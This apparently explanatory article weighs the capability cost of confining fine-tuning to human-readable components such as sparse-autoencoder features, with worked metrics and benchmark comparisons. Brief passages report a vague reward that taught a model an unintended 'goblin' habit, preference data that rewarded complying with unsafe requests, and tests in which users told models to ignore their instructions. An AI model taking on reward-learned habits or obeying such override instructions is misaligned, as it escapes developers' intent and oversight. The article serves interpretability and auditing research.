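# The capability cost of confining fine-tuning to human-readable components

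## What it means to confine fine-tuning to readable components

A language model is a neural network that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, training it further on smaller, more carefully chosen data so that it follows instructions, refuses some requests or reasons in a particular format. Fine-tuning ordinarily changes the weights in ways that nobody can read.

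Several research groups have tried to make the changes from fine-tuning readable by design, by letting training act only through components with human-readable descriptions, such as a direction inside the network labelled "flattery", a named concept or a written rule. A fixed set of such components is a readable basis, and a change made only through that set is a confined update. Confinement may reduce performance, because the most useful change may have no short description. The legibility tax is the performance a model loses under a confined update, compared with the same training left unconstrained.

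### What post-training does

The training stages after pretraining are called post-training. Most companies keep the details of theirs private, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and intermediate versions of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Their recipe follows the three usual stages in order.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Each example pairs a prompt with a finished answer, and training raises the probability of that answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Olmo 3*'s examples include demonstrations of tool use, which means calling an outside software function when a request needs one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused this part of the recipe, reports 2.1 million examples for this stage, about 228,000 of them on tool use.

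Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and widens the gap in probability between them. The same recipe uses about 150,000 pairs. Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the lengths of answers in some of this data so that the model would learn to be brief.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a mathematics problem, the rule can check the final answer against the known one. Other rewards are vaguer, and the model can learn habits from them that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers mentioning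 goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem without them. The habit spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, and some of the model's answers that mentioned these creatures ended up in later supervised data. Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but OpenAI did not trace the cause, which it found by comparing outputs, until GPT-5.5 was already in training.

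### Why nobody can read the weight change

Sheer size is part of the trouble, but a smaller change is no easier to read. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and trains only a small matrix product added to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, $r$ is a small number called the rank, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, trained LoRA at rank 4 on Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with 9.24 billion parameters. The adapter had about 4.5 million trainable numbers, or 0.048% of the model, and none of them has a meaning of its own. LoRA limits how much can change but doesn't require the change to be readable, so it counts as an unconstrained update here.

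The deeper reason is how networks store information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) reviews the evidence that single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Suppose a neuron responds both to legal citations and to French verbs. A weight change that strengthens it will affect both, and a reader can't tell from the weight which of the two the training data rewarded. According to the leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions instead of a neuron each. This works only if each concept is rarely active.

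If concepts are directions, the place to look for them is the activation, the vector of numbers that the model holds at one layer for one token. In Gemma-2-9B this vector has 3,584 entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the form that Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, use, an encoder turns the activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer list of numbers $\mathbf{f}$, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$:

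$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$, where $\alpha$ is now the weight on sparsity. The first term penalises errors in the copy, and the second pushes most entries of $\mathbf{f}$ to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature, and the matching entry of $\mathbf{f}$ is how strongly that feature is present. The language model stays frozen during this training. Researchers then label a feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes, and often have another language model write the label.

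Features can also be used to steer a model, which means changing its behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Steering with feature $i$ gives $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \lambda\mathbf{w}_i$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the original activation vector, $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the feature's direction and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change.

### Four practices that are easy to confuse

Papers use the word "interpretable" for at least four ways of bringing readable components into training. These methods differ in what a reader can know about the finished model.

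One way is to confine what training may change. In the feature-steering adapter of Ferrao and colleagues, the model's own weights stay frozen, and a small trained network uses each activation to set how far each SAE feature is turned up or down. Training affects the model only through these adjustments, and each adjustment belongs to a feature that can be labeled. A reader can see what the adapter did on a given token but cannot simply read off the rule behind it, because the matrix that determines when to move each feature is as opaque as any other weights. For an adapter for Gemma-2-9B with 16,384 features, that matrix has about 59 million entries.

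Another way is to use a concept bottleneck, a layer that makes a model's output pass through named concepts, as in the language model Steerling-8B. This is more demanding than a feature-steering adapter, because the concepts have to carry the model's whole output and not just the change made by fine-tuning. Sharkey and colleagues report that when GPT-4's activations were replaced with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. This shows how demanding the requirement can be, although the SAE was inserted after training and the model was not built around concepts. Adapters can avoid this loss by adding back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. If a bottleneck design also lets part of the output bypass the concepts, that part is its residual share, and the concepts do not explain it.

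A different family of methods uses concepts to shape the training signal and leaves the weights free. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the reasoning in a formula. Post-training usually maximises a reward $r$ while penalising distance from the starting model $\pi_0$, and the best possible result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right),$$

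where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. If the reward mixes several independent qualities, each quality contributes its own term inside the exponent, and some of those terms will be accidents of the data. A developer who can score an unwanted quality $u$ can subtract it, training on $r' = r - \lambda s_u$ instead of $r$. Filtering the data, steering the model during training, and adding a prompt that already accounts for the unwanted quality all aim at the same effect. What comes out is an ordinary unreadable weight change which, if the method worked, lacks one lesson.

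The last practice uses readable directions only as a starting point. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) identify the features whose activity differs most between safe and unsafe answers, compress their directions into a small set of perpendicular ones, and use these to initialise LoRA's matrix $B$. $B$ can then move away from them during training. An optional penalty discourages activations from leaving the chosen subspace but does not prevent it. Even the starting directions are blends of several features, so they no longer carry one label each. The method reached a 99.6% safety rate on Gemma-2-9B, 7.4 points above full fine-tuning. That is a good result for an initialisation, but it is not evidence that confining fine-tuning to readable components preserves or improves capability, since nothing forced the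 final update to stay readable.

Fine-tuning is confined to readable components if a list of labelled components, with an amount for each, accounts for what training did to the finished model. Updates restricted to such components meet this test by construction, and concept bottlenecks meet it except for the share handled by their residual. Shaping the training signal or starting from a readable model may be useful, but neither meets the test.

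### Sparsity does the restricting

The usual SAE dictionaries can express almost any change to an activation if there is no limit on how many features may move, so the legibility tax does not come from changes that the dictionary cannot express. The public SAEs that Prasanth K used for Gemma-2-9B, for example, have 16,384 features for an activation of 3,584 dimensions, and any 3,584 linearly independent features are enough to build every possible change to the activation. Almost any change therefore has infinitely many "readable" expressions, but each may be a list of thousands of small adjustments that no person could make sense of.

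Suppose, as a toy case, that the activation has two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. Any two of them can produce every change, so the dictionary rules out nothing unless the number of features that may move is limited. If only one may move and the target change is $(1,1)$, the closest available change is 1.4 times $(0.6,0.8)$, which leaves an error of 14% of the target's length. If the target is $(0.8,-0.6)$, the closest is 0.8 times $(1,0)$, and the error is 60%. The error therefore depends both on how few features may move and on whether the target lies close to a combination of that few.

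Ferrao and colleagues prove a version of this for their adapter. As long as the set of moving features stays the same, the adapter changes the activation by $A\mathbf{x}$ plus a constant, with $A = W_{\text{dec}}MW_a$, where $W_a$ is the adapter's own weight matrix and $M$ is a diagonal matrix with a one for each feature that moves and zeros elsewhere. If $k$ features move, the rank of $A$ is at most $k$ (or the activation's dimension, if that is smaller). The adapter therefore affects later layers as a LoRA update of rank at most $k$ would, if its directions had to come from the dictionary. On Gemma-2-9B, the adapter moved 58 features per token on average. Rank 58 is high for LoRA, where ranks between 4 and 32 are common, so the main restriction at that layer is the fixed choice of directions.

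The 58 features can change from one token to the next. Ferrao and colleagues found a small group of features in constant use and a long tail of rarely used ones, so an update that is sparse at every token can still affect a great many features over a dataset, and someone has to read them all. The adapter also works at a single layer and receives only that layer's activation, which limits what it can learn whether or not the basis is readable.

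Performance does not improve steadily as the limit loosens. In a test on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, Ferrao and colleagues kept only the largest adjustments for each input and varied the share from 0.1% to 12.8% of all features. Training loss was lowest at 1.6%, where it was 2.69. An adapter that learned how many features to adjust reached a lower loss of 2.60 with only 0.55%. A looser limit lets the adapter express more, but training may not find a better solution. A limit can also be too tight, since a very strong sparsity penalty made the loss worse in a separate sweep.

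Prasanth K took the change that LoRA had made to Gemma-2-9B's activations and passed it through the public SAEs. At all six layers and all four ranks, the error was larger than the change itself, so an output of zero would have been a closer match. These errors mainly show that the encoder is the wrong tool for this test, so they do not prove that the geometry is wrong or that readable features cannot express what LoRA learned. The encoder was trained only on whole activations, and a difference between two activations is a different kind of input. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) examined the same problem in vectors made by subtraction. Ordinary activations have consistently large components along certain features, which subtraction cancels and rescaling does not restore. A fairer test would search the dictionary directly for the few features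 whose sum comes closest to LoRA's change.

### What the readability is for

The first benefit of confining fine-tuning to readable components should be that people can audit what training taught the model. Ferrao and colleagues trained their adapter on a public preference dataset and sorted the features by label into two groups, one about style and formatting and the other about matters such as honesty and safety. In Gemma-2-2B, switching off the adapter's use of the style features raised the preference loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while switching off the honesty and safety group raised it only to 2.63. In this setup, at least, the adapter had mostly learned the style and formatting of preferred answers.

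Readable features can also expose bad data, ideally before training. Bhalla and colleagues compared the features active in chosen and rejected answers across the preference data released with *Olmo 3*, and used the differences to predict which groups of features would grow stronger. The predictions closely matched the changes after training ($R^2 = 0.9$). They also led the researchers to examples that rewarded complying with unsafe requests, and the model scored lower on safety after preference training than before.

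That result did not require confinement, which weakens the case for giving up capability in exchange for legibility. An unconfined update can also be partly read after training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied a fixed SAE to an ordinary reinforcement-learning run and found that the features that grew with the reward were mostly paragraph breaks, newlines and markers between reasoning steps. Confinement makes the reading complete. An SAE shows only the part of an unconfined update that it happens to capture, but an auditor who reads every adjustment in a confined update has read the whole change, if the labels are accurate.

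The third use is removing an unwanted lesson. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a model that is trained on arithmetic written in pirate-speak and learns both the arithmetic and the pirate style. SAE features can split a single training step into labelled parts, some for mathematics and some for pirate style. Goodfire warns that deleting the pirate part fails when the weights are unconstrained, because training finds another way to express the same thing. A confined update leaves fewer ways to do so, though a dictionary of many thousands of features may well contain others that can carry part of the barred lesson under a different label. When Ferrao and colleagues barred the style features and trained again, Gemma-2-2B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, rose from 56.1 to 60.1, while its preference loss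 worsened from 2.58 to 3.90.

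## Measuring the cost against the right comparison

To weigh these benefits, a developer needs to measure how much capability is lost by requiring the update to be readable. Comparing it with ordinary fine-tuning can overstate that loss. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning brings a model to 80 on some benchmark and fine-tuning through readable features brings it to 65. Readability may not account for all 15 points, because the readable update was probably also smaller than the ordinary one and probably acted at a single layer. An unreadable update with the same two limits might have lost most of the 15 points too.

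### The tax and the recovery fraction

The calculation needs three scores on the same test. $S$ is the score of the starting model, $U$ the score after unconstrained fine-tuning and $C$ the score after confined fine-tuning. Then

$$\text{legibility tax} = U - C, \qquad \text{recovery fraction} = \frac{C - S}{U - S}.$$

If the starting model in the example scores 50, the tax is 15 points and the recovery fraction is 50%. The tax is in the benchmark's own units. The recovery fraction has no units, which makes it useful for comparing results across benchmarks. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports its results as recovery fractions. For a loss, where lower is better, the tax becomes $C - U$ and the recovery fraction keeps the same formula. One can also express a loss gap as the extra training compute needed to close it.

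Both formulas assume that the two runs differ only in the constraint. The runs should use the same data, objective and number of examples, and the experimenter should tune each with equal care. Experiments in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, put the best learning rate (roughly, the size of each training step) for LoRA at about ten times that for full fine-tuning. An experimenter who used the same rate for both would put one at a disadvantage, and might then report that disadvantage as a finding about the method.

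### When the recovery fraction is misleading

The recovery fraction divides by the gain from unconstrained training, so it is unreliable when that gain is small. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training just 13 parameters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the model scored 88.2% before training, 91.7% after full fine-tuning, and 91.8% after the 13-parameter update, a recovery fraction of 103%. But because full fine-tuning gained only 3.5 points, a one-point chance difference in the 13-parameter score would move the fraction by 29 percentage points.

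On Minerva Math, a harder benchmark, the same update raised the score from 25.7% to 27.1%, while full fine-tuning reached 38.6%, so the update recovered 11% of the gain. On the six-benchmark average, it recovered 66%. Quoting only one of these figures could make the update look perfect, nearly useless or middling. Small test sets add to the problem. AIME24, another of the six, has 30 problems, and full fine-tuning gained five of them, so one lucky answer adds 20 percentage points to the recovery.

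A starting score can also be too low. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) reports a GSM8K score of 1.08% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B before any instruction training, and 66.03% for the instruction-trained version. The paper's training reward required the answer to appear inside a particular typesetting command. If the test did too, the base model probably got many questions wrong because it didn't use the command. Even a very small update can teach a format, which raises $C$ and $U$ together and pushes the recovery fraction towards 100%, whether or not the model gets better at mathematics. Explaining the format in the prompt gives a fairer starting score.

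Unconstrained fine-tuning sometimes scores lower than the constrained version. Sinii and colleagues trained the same base model on GSM8K and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model scored 0.76% before training, 16.86% after full fine-tuning, and 22.81% with one trained vector per layer, a recovery fraction of 137%. They suggest that training so few numbers guards against overfitting. They also tried only a narrow range of training settings, so a better-tuned full run might have scored higher than the vectors.

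The remedy is to run several unconstrained methods and take the best as $U$. The choice of $U$ can change the measured cost considerably. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) averaged accuracy over 17 tasks and 18 models. The starting models scored 0.620, full fine-tuning 0.718 and LoRA 0.745. Training one vector per layer scored 0.746, so its gain over the starting models was 129% of full fine-tuning's but 101% of LoRA's.

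The recovery fraction is meaningless if unconstrained training makes the model worse, as happened to safety scores during *Olmo 3*'s preference training. If $S = 60$, $U = 55$ and $C = 58$, the formula gives 40%, but this means the confined update reproduced 40% of the damage. A recovery fraction is safe to quote only alongside the three scores used to calculate it and their spread over repeated runs.

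### Finding the cause of a gap

The untouched model and full fine-tuning give $S$ and $U$, but they don't show what causes the gap between $U$ and $C$. The most useful additional comparison is an opaque update of the same size and at the same layer as the confined one, because the two differ only in whether training can choose its own directions. To separate the effect of size from that of location, the experimenter also needs an opaque update of the same size that can act anywhere in the network. Another control replaces the readable dictionary with the same number of random directions and keeps the same limit on how many can move at once.

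The scores below extend the earlier example and are invented.

| Invented run | Score | Points lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 80 | |
| Small opaque update, all layers | 77 | 3 (size) |
| Opaque update of the same size, layer 20 only | 71 | 6 (location) |
| Readable features, layer 20 only | 65 | 6 (readable basis) |
| Random directions, layer 20 only | 60 | |
| Untouched model | 50 | |

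Only 6 of the 15 points lost come from the readable basis. Any small update at layer 20 would have lost the other 9, but a developer who knew only the total might give up on readable fine-tuning. Knowing the split can also help the developer decide what to try next. If the loss comes from the update's size, the developer can let more features change. If it comes from the location, they can use dictionaries at more layers, and if it comes from the basis, they can use a better dictionary.

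In the example, the readable features beat random directions by 5 points, so it matters which directions the dictionary holds. If the random directions had also scored 65, the score would not be evidence that the features correspond to anything the task needs. That outcome is plausible. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions in which the encoder or the decoder was frozen at random values. In a test of how well five features together can detect a concept, the frozen versions trailed by only 3–8%. A version whose decoder directions could move slightly from their random start reconstructed activations about as well as a trained SAE. These tests involve reading activations rather than fine-tuning, but they show how much a large random dictionary can achieve.

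The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps. If an update of unlimited size at layer 20 scored 73, then restricting location first would give a location cost of 7 points and a size cost of 2. The basis cost stays at 6 as long as that step comes last. Noise is a bigger problem. If each score has a standard error of 1 point, each difference has a standard error of about 1.4, so the 3-point size cost is only just distinguishable from zero.

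"The same size" is also hard to define. On Gemma-2-9B, the feature-steering adapter of Ferrao and colleagues has about 13 times as many trainable parameters as a rank-4 LoRA, yet it adjusts only a few dozen features on a given token. Choosing an opaque adapter with the same number of parameters would therefore give a different comparison from choosing one with the same rank. The closest match might be an adapter with the same structure but trainable output directions, though these add parameters. It seems best to run more than one comparison and check whether the conclusion holds.

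### What small size costs

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, restricting fine-tuning to a small update loses very little accuracy. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on MATH, tuning the learning rate separately for each condition. LoRA at rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise. This is less surprising given how little information the training supplies. Marking an answer right or wrong provides about one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 LoRA for this model has about 3 million parameters in which to store them.

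Morris and colleagues wanted to go far below rank 1, and designed a method called TinyLoRA to do so. It starts from the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix, which splits the matrix into output directions $Q$, strengths $\Sigma$ and input directions $V$. TinyLoRA keeps the few strongest directions and trains only a short vector $v$ that recombines them:

$$W' = W + Q\,\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

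Each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix. Different weight matrices can share the same $v$, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable number.

Training just 13 parameters on GSM8K alone raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on that benchmark from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Across the six benchmarks, training 196 parameters raised the average from 40.3% to 53.2%, which is 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2%. The six-benchmark comparison is less exact because Morris and colleagues took the starting and full fine-tuning scores from an earlier paper. That paper gives the same model a starting score of 88.2% on GSM8K, compared with 76% in their own runs.

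Qwen may also be unusually easy to improve at mathematics. Thinking Machines avoided it for their main mathematics runs because its pretraining data included material that improves mathematics scores. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to match Qwen's performance, and barely improved with fewer than five parameters. They suggest that the knowledge is already in the model and that training only has to change its style, for instance by making solutions longer.

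Results from trained steering vectors support the same conclusion. In experiments by Sinii and colleagues, training one vector per layer matched full fine-tuning on GSM8K for the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, at 87.22%. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it scored 79.89% against 86.49% for full fine-tuning, and a rank-4 LoRA closed most of the gap with 85.41%. *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up by Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), examined what such vectors do. The last-layer vector mainly changes the first word of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely, which is hard to call a new mathematical skill.

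Supervised training on finished answers takes more capacity. Morris and colleagues' model reached only 83% with 13 trained parameters and 84% with 120. They argue that a demonstration contains many details irrelevant to solving the problem, and that the objective makes the model learn those too. Still, a few million parameters can be enough to recover most of full fine-tuning's gain. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with a rank-1 LoRA on solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and recovered 73–90% of that gain on three reasoning benchmarks.

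Gröger and colleagues offer the broadest evidence and an explanation for it. They split the output of each trained LoRA into an average over all inputs and a remainder that varies with the input. Keeping only the average preserved 85% of LoRA's gain on their 17 tasks. They then trained one constant vector per layer directly. This required 40,000 parameters on Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 9.2 million for a rank-8 LoRA, and average accuracy across all 18 models matched LoRA's. Because the vectors are the same for every input, the frozen model must do all the processing that distinguishes one question from another. On tasks with fixed answer options, some of the gain may again be due to format.

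If small updates work by drawing on abilities the model already has, they should fail where the ability is missing. Gröger and colleagues tested this on early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. After 9 billion tokens, a rank-8 LoRA could get the model to write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while constant vectors could do so for 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the two methods performed about equally well.

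New facts are another hard case, because the update has to store them. Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each hold 208 bits. A random ten-digit telephone number takes about 33 bits, so the 13-number update could store six of them at best. Thinking Machines saw a similar limit at a larger scale. On supervised datasets, low-rank LoRA kept pace with full fine-tuning for a while and then learned more slowly, and it slowed sooner at lower ranks. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* found that LoRA at common low ranks did much worse than full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, with training sets of up to about 20 billion tokens. A confined update that had to teach a model a company's whole product catalogue might therefore fall far behind full fine-tuning for reasons that have little to do with readability.

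The choice of which weights to train matters even when the number of trained parameters is similar. Thinking Machines compared two LoRAs on Llama-3.1-8B, one applied only to the attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and the other only to the MLP layers, which process each token separately. The attention-only LoRA did clearly worse, although it had slightly more parameters (250 million versus 240 million).

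### What the readable basis costs

Evidence on the basis comes mostly from steering and not from fine-tuning proper. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark from the labels of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. A method has to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the model's answers to unrelated instructions. A language-model judge then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

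$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives zero, so a method gains nothing by making the model repeat "bridge" over and over.

Adding the SAE feature with the matching label scored 0.165 on average. ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction for each concept from 144 examples, scored 0.543. LoRA scored 0.615, full fine-tuning 0.676 (on the smaller model only) and prompting 0.894. Only the comparison between the SAE feature and ReFT-r1 bears on the choice of basis. Each adds one direction at one layer, so the interventions match in size and location, and the gap of 0.378 appears to come entirely from the basis.

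The comparison is imperfect because the result also depends on which feature was chosen. If the label is wrong, the method steers with the wrong feature, and the dictionary may contain a better one. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to shallow automatic labels. They also tried choosing the feature that best detected the concept in the training examples, which did no better (0.157). *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that choosing features by their effect on the model's output closes most of the gap, and that the inputs that activate a feature are a poor guide to how well it steers.

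Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reached a similar conclusion by relabelling features. They matched features of Gemma-2-9B to topic tags on posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, kept the 50 best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength for each. Steering with these features came close to the LoRA score in *AxBench*, though prompting remained ahead. This is weaker evidence for SAEs than it appears, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose labels to suit the features, whereas a developer starts with a behaviour and needs a feature to suit it. Their result shows that some features steer well, but not how often the dictionary contains the one a developer wants.

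A poorly trained opaque baseline can also distort the comparison. *AxBench* includes a plain learned steering vector, trained with a less suitable recipe, that scored 0.026. If that had been the only opaque baseline, SAE features would have appeared to outperform opaque methods.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a better recipe, which trains steering vectors on pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. Its objective, RePS, makes the answer with the concept more likely when the vector is added to the activations, and the other answer more likely when the activations' component along the vector is removed. Training also varies the strength at random so that the vector works over a range of strengths.

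Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took prompting itself as the teacher. A prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while an ordinary steering vector pushes equally everywhere. They trained one direction per layer, along with a simple rule that sets its strength from each token's activation, to reproduce the activations that a successful prompt causes. They also gathered earlier scores on the layer-20 concepts of both models:

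| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature, one layer | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| ReFT-r1 direction, one layer | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS direction, one layer | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| LoRA trained with RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Prompt-imitating directions, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The gap between an SAE feature and the best opaque direction at one layer has grown since *AxBench* appeared. Training on preferences widened it to 0.70 on the larger model. The newest opaque methods also beat prompting, at least here. Gröger and colleagues report 0.87 on Gemma-2-2B for their constant vectors, which need no token-by-token rule. Part of this progress comes from training vectors at more layers. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained a fixed-strength vector at every layer instead of one, the score rose from 0.504 to 0.792 on the smaller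 model and from 0.633 to 0.757 on the larger. That change also multiplies the number of trained values, so it doesn't completely isolate the effect of location.

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) makes a more closely matched comparison and gets a different result. It steers answers towards the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks learning goals from remembering to creating. Optimising sparse features gave the best score on five of the six levels under *AxBench*'s scoring. On "Understand", for instance, it scored 0.950, against 0.907 for a dense counterpart. Six styles of answer are weak evidence for a general claim, but sparsity evidently does not have to reduce performance.

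*AxBench* scores, however, should not be used to measure how much capability is lost by confining fine-tuning to features. The SAE method in *AxBench* is limited to one feature per concept and is not trained on the task, while fine-tuning through features can combine dozens of them and learn how much of each to use. The benchmark supports only the narrower conclusion that a single feature picked by its label is a much worse tool than a single direction that training was free to choose.

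### Why one benchmark is not enough

Heyman and Vandeputte also tested their methods on format instructions from IFEval, a benchmark where a script checks whether the model obeyed. With the method that beat prompting on *AxBench*, Gemma-2-9B followed 71.3% of the instructions, compared with 85.7% with prompting. With a fixed vector at one layer, which had scored a respectable 0.633 on *AxBench*, it followed 13.4%, compared with 11.4% with no instruction or steering. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, and one direction per type of instruction cannot represent that number. A readable update could therefore appear to lose little capability or a great deal, depending on which of the two benchmarks its developer used.

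Unrelated abilities also need testing, because they can get worse while the target score rises. In *AxBench*, stronger steering made every method worse at following the instruction, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model. A constraint can also help preserve other abilities. Frankle and colleagues found that LoRA preserved performance outside the training domain better than full fine-tuning did. A confined update might therefore score lower on the target task but partly offset that loss by doing better on other tasks, which a test of the target task alone would miss.

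Open-ended writing needs its own test because most of the evidence on small updates comes from tasks with one correct answer. A model can solve every problem in GSM8K in wooden or repetitive prose. Automatic judges help, but Jørgensen and Hansen found cases where *AxBench*'s judge gave no credit for a concept that was plainly present. The Gemma-2 answers in that benchmark stop at 128 tokens, which is too short to show whether a long document drifts or repeats itself. It is slower but more convincing to have people compare pairs of long answers without knowing which model wrote which.

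The gap can reverse outside the training distribution. When Sinii and colleagues trained the base Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, steering vectors scored 6.13 points below full fine-tuning on GSM8K but 5.95 points above it on the harder MATH problems. Hostile users also take a model outside its training data. Wu and colleagues used their preference-trained vectors to suppress concepts in Gemma-3-27B, and in ordinary use a prompt scored higher, 1.258 to 1.031. On a set of 20 rules, with users who told the model to ignore its instructions, the prompt scored at most 0.275 and the vector scored 0.734.

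## Training a model only through its sparse features

*AxBench* steered with one feature at a time, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning can achieve with a whole dictionary of features. Ferrao and colleagues tested this more directly with an adapter called Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL). On two Gemma-2 models, FSRL learned its training objective about as well as full fine-tuning did, and a reader can list every feature it adjusted. But the adapted models wrote very poor text, and the experiment lacks the comparisons needed to tell whether using readable features was the cause.

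### How the adapter works

FSRL starts from an instruction-tuned model and freezes its weights. At layer 12 it uses the activation $\mathbf{x}$ in two ways. A public SAE, also frozen, turns it into feature strengths $\mathbf{f}$. A trained adapter turns the same activation into a list $\mathbf{v}$, with one adjustment for each feature in the dictionary:

$$\mathbf{z} = W_a\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_a, \qquad v_i = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\,\max(|z_i| - \tau_i,\ 0)$$

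Training sets the matrix $W_a$, the offsets $\mathbf{b}_a$ and the thresholds $\tau_i$. If a feature's threshold is 0.2, a value of 0.5 becomes an adjustment of 0.3, a value of −0.5 becomes −0.3, and any value between −0.2 and 0.2 leaves the feature unchanged. In an earlier version of the design, letting the adapter turn features down as well as up reduced the loss from 2.71 to 2.60 and the number of features adjusted per token from 930 to 360.

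The adjustments are then added to the feature strengths, negative results become zero, and the SAE's decoder turns the difference into a correction to the activation:

$$\mathbf{f}' = \max(\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{v},\ 0), \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + W_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{f}' - \mathbf{f})$$

The adapter can raise a feature's value without limit, and can switch on a feature that was inactive, but it cannot push a value below zero. The later layers then run as usual on the corrected activation.

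Despite the method's name, the model does not write answers and receive rewards for them during training. It learns from fixed pairs of answers in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For a prompt $q$ with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w \mid q) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l \mid q) - \gamma\right) + \alpha\|\mathbf{v}\|_1$$

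The first term is SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), an existing objective that compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and shrinks as the chosen answer's average rises relative to the other's. $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta = 10$ sets the scale and $\gamma = 5$ is the target margin. With these settings, the term equals 5.0 when the two averages are the same. Because SimPO depends only on the gap between the averages, a model can lower its loss while making both answers less probable. The second term penalises the total size of the adjustments, which keeps them sparse.

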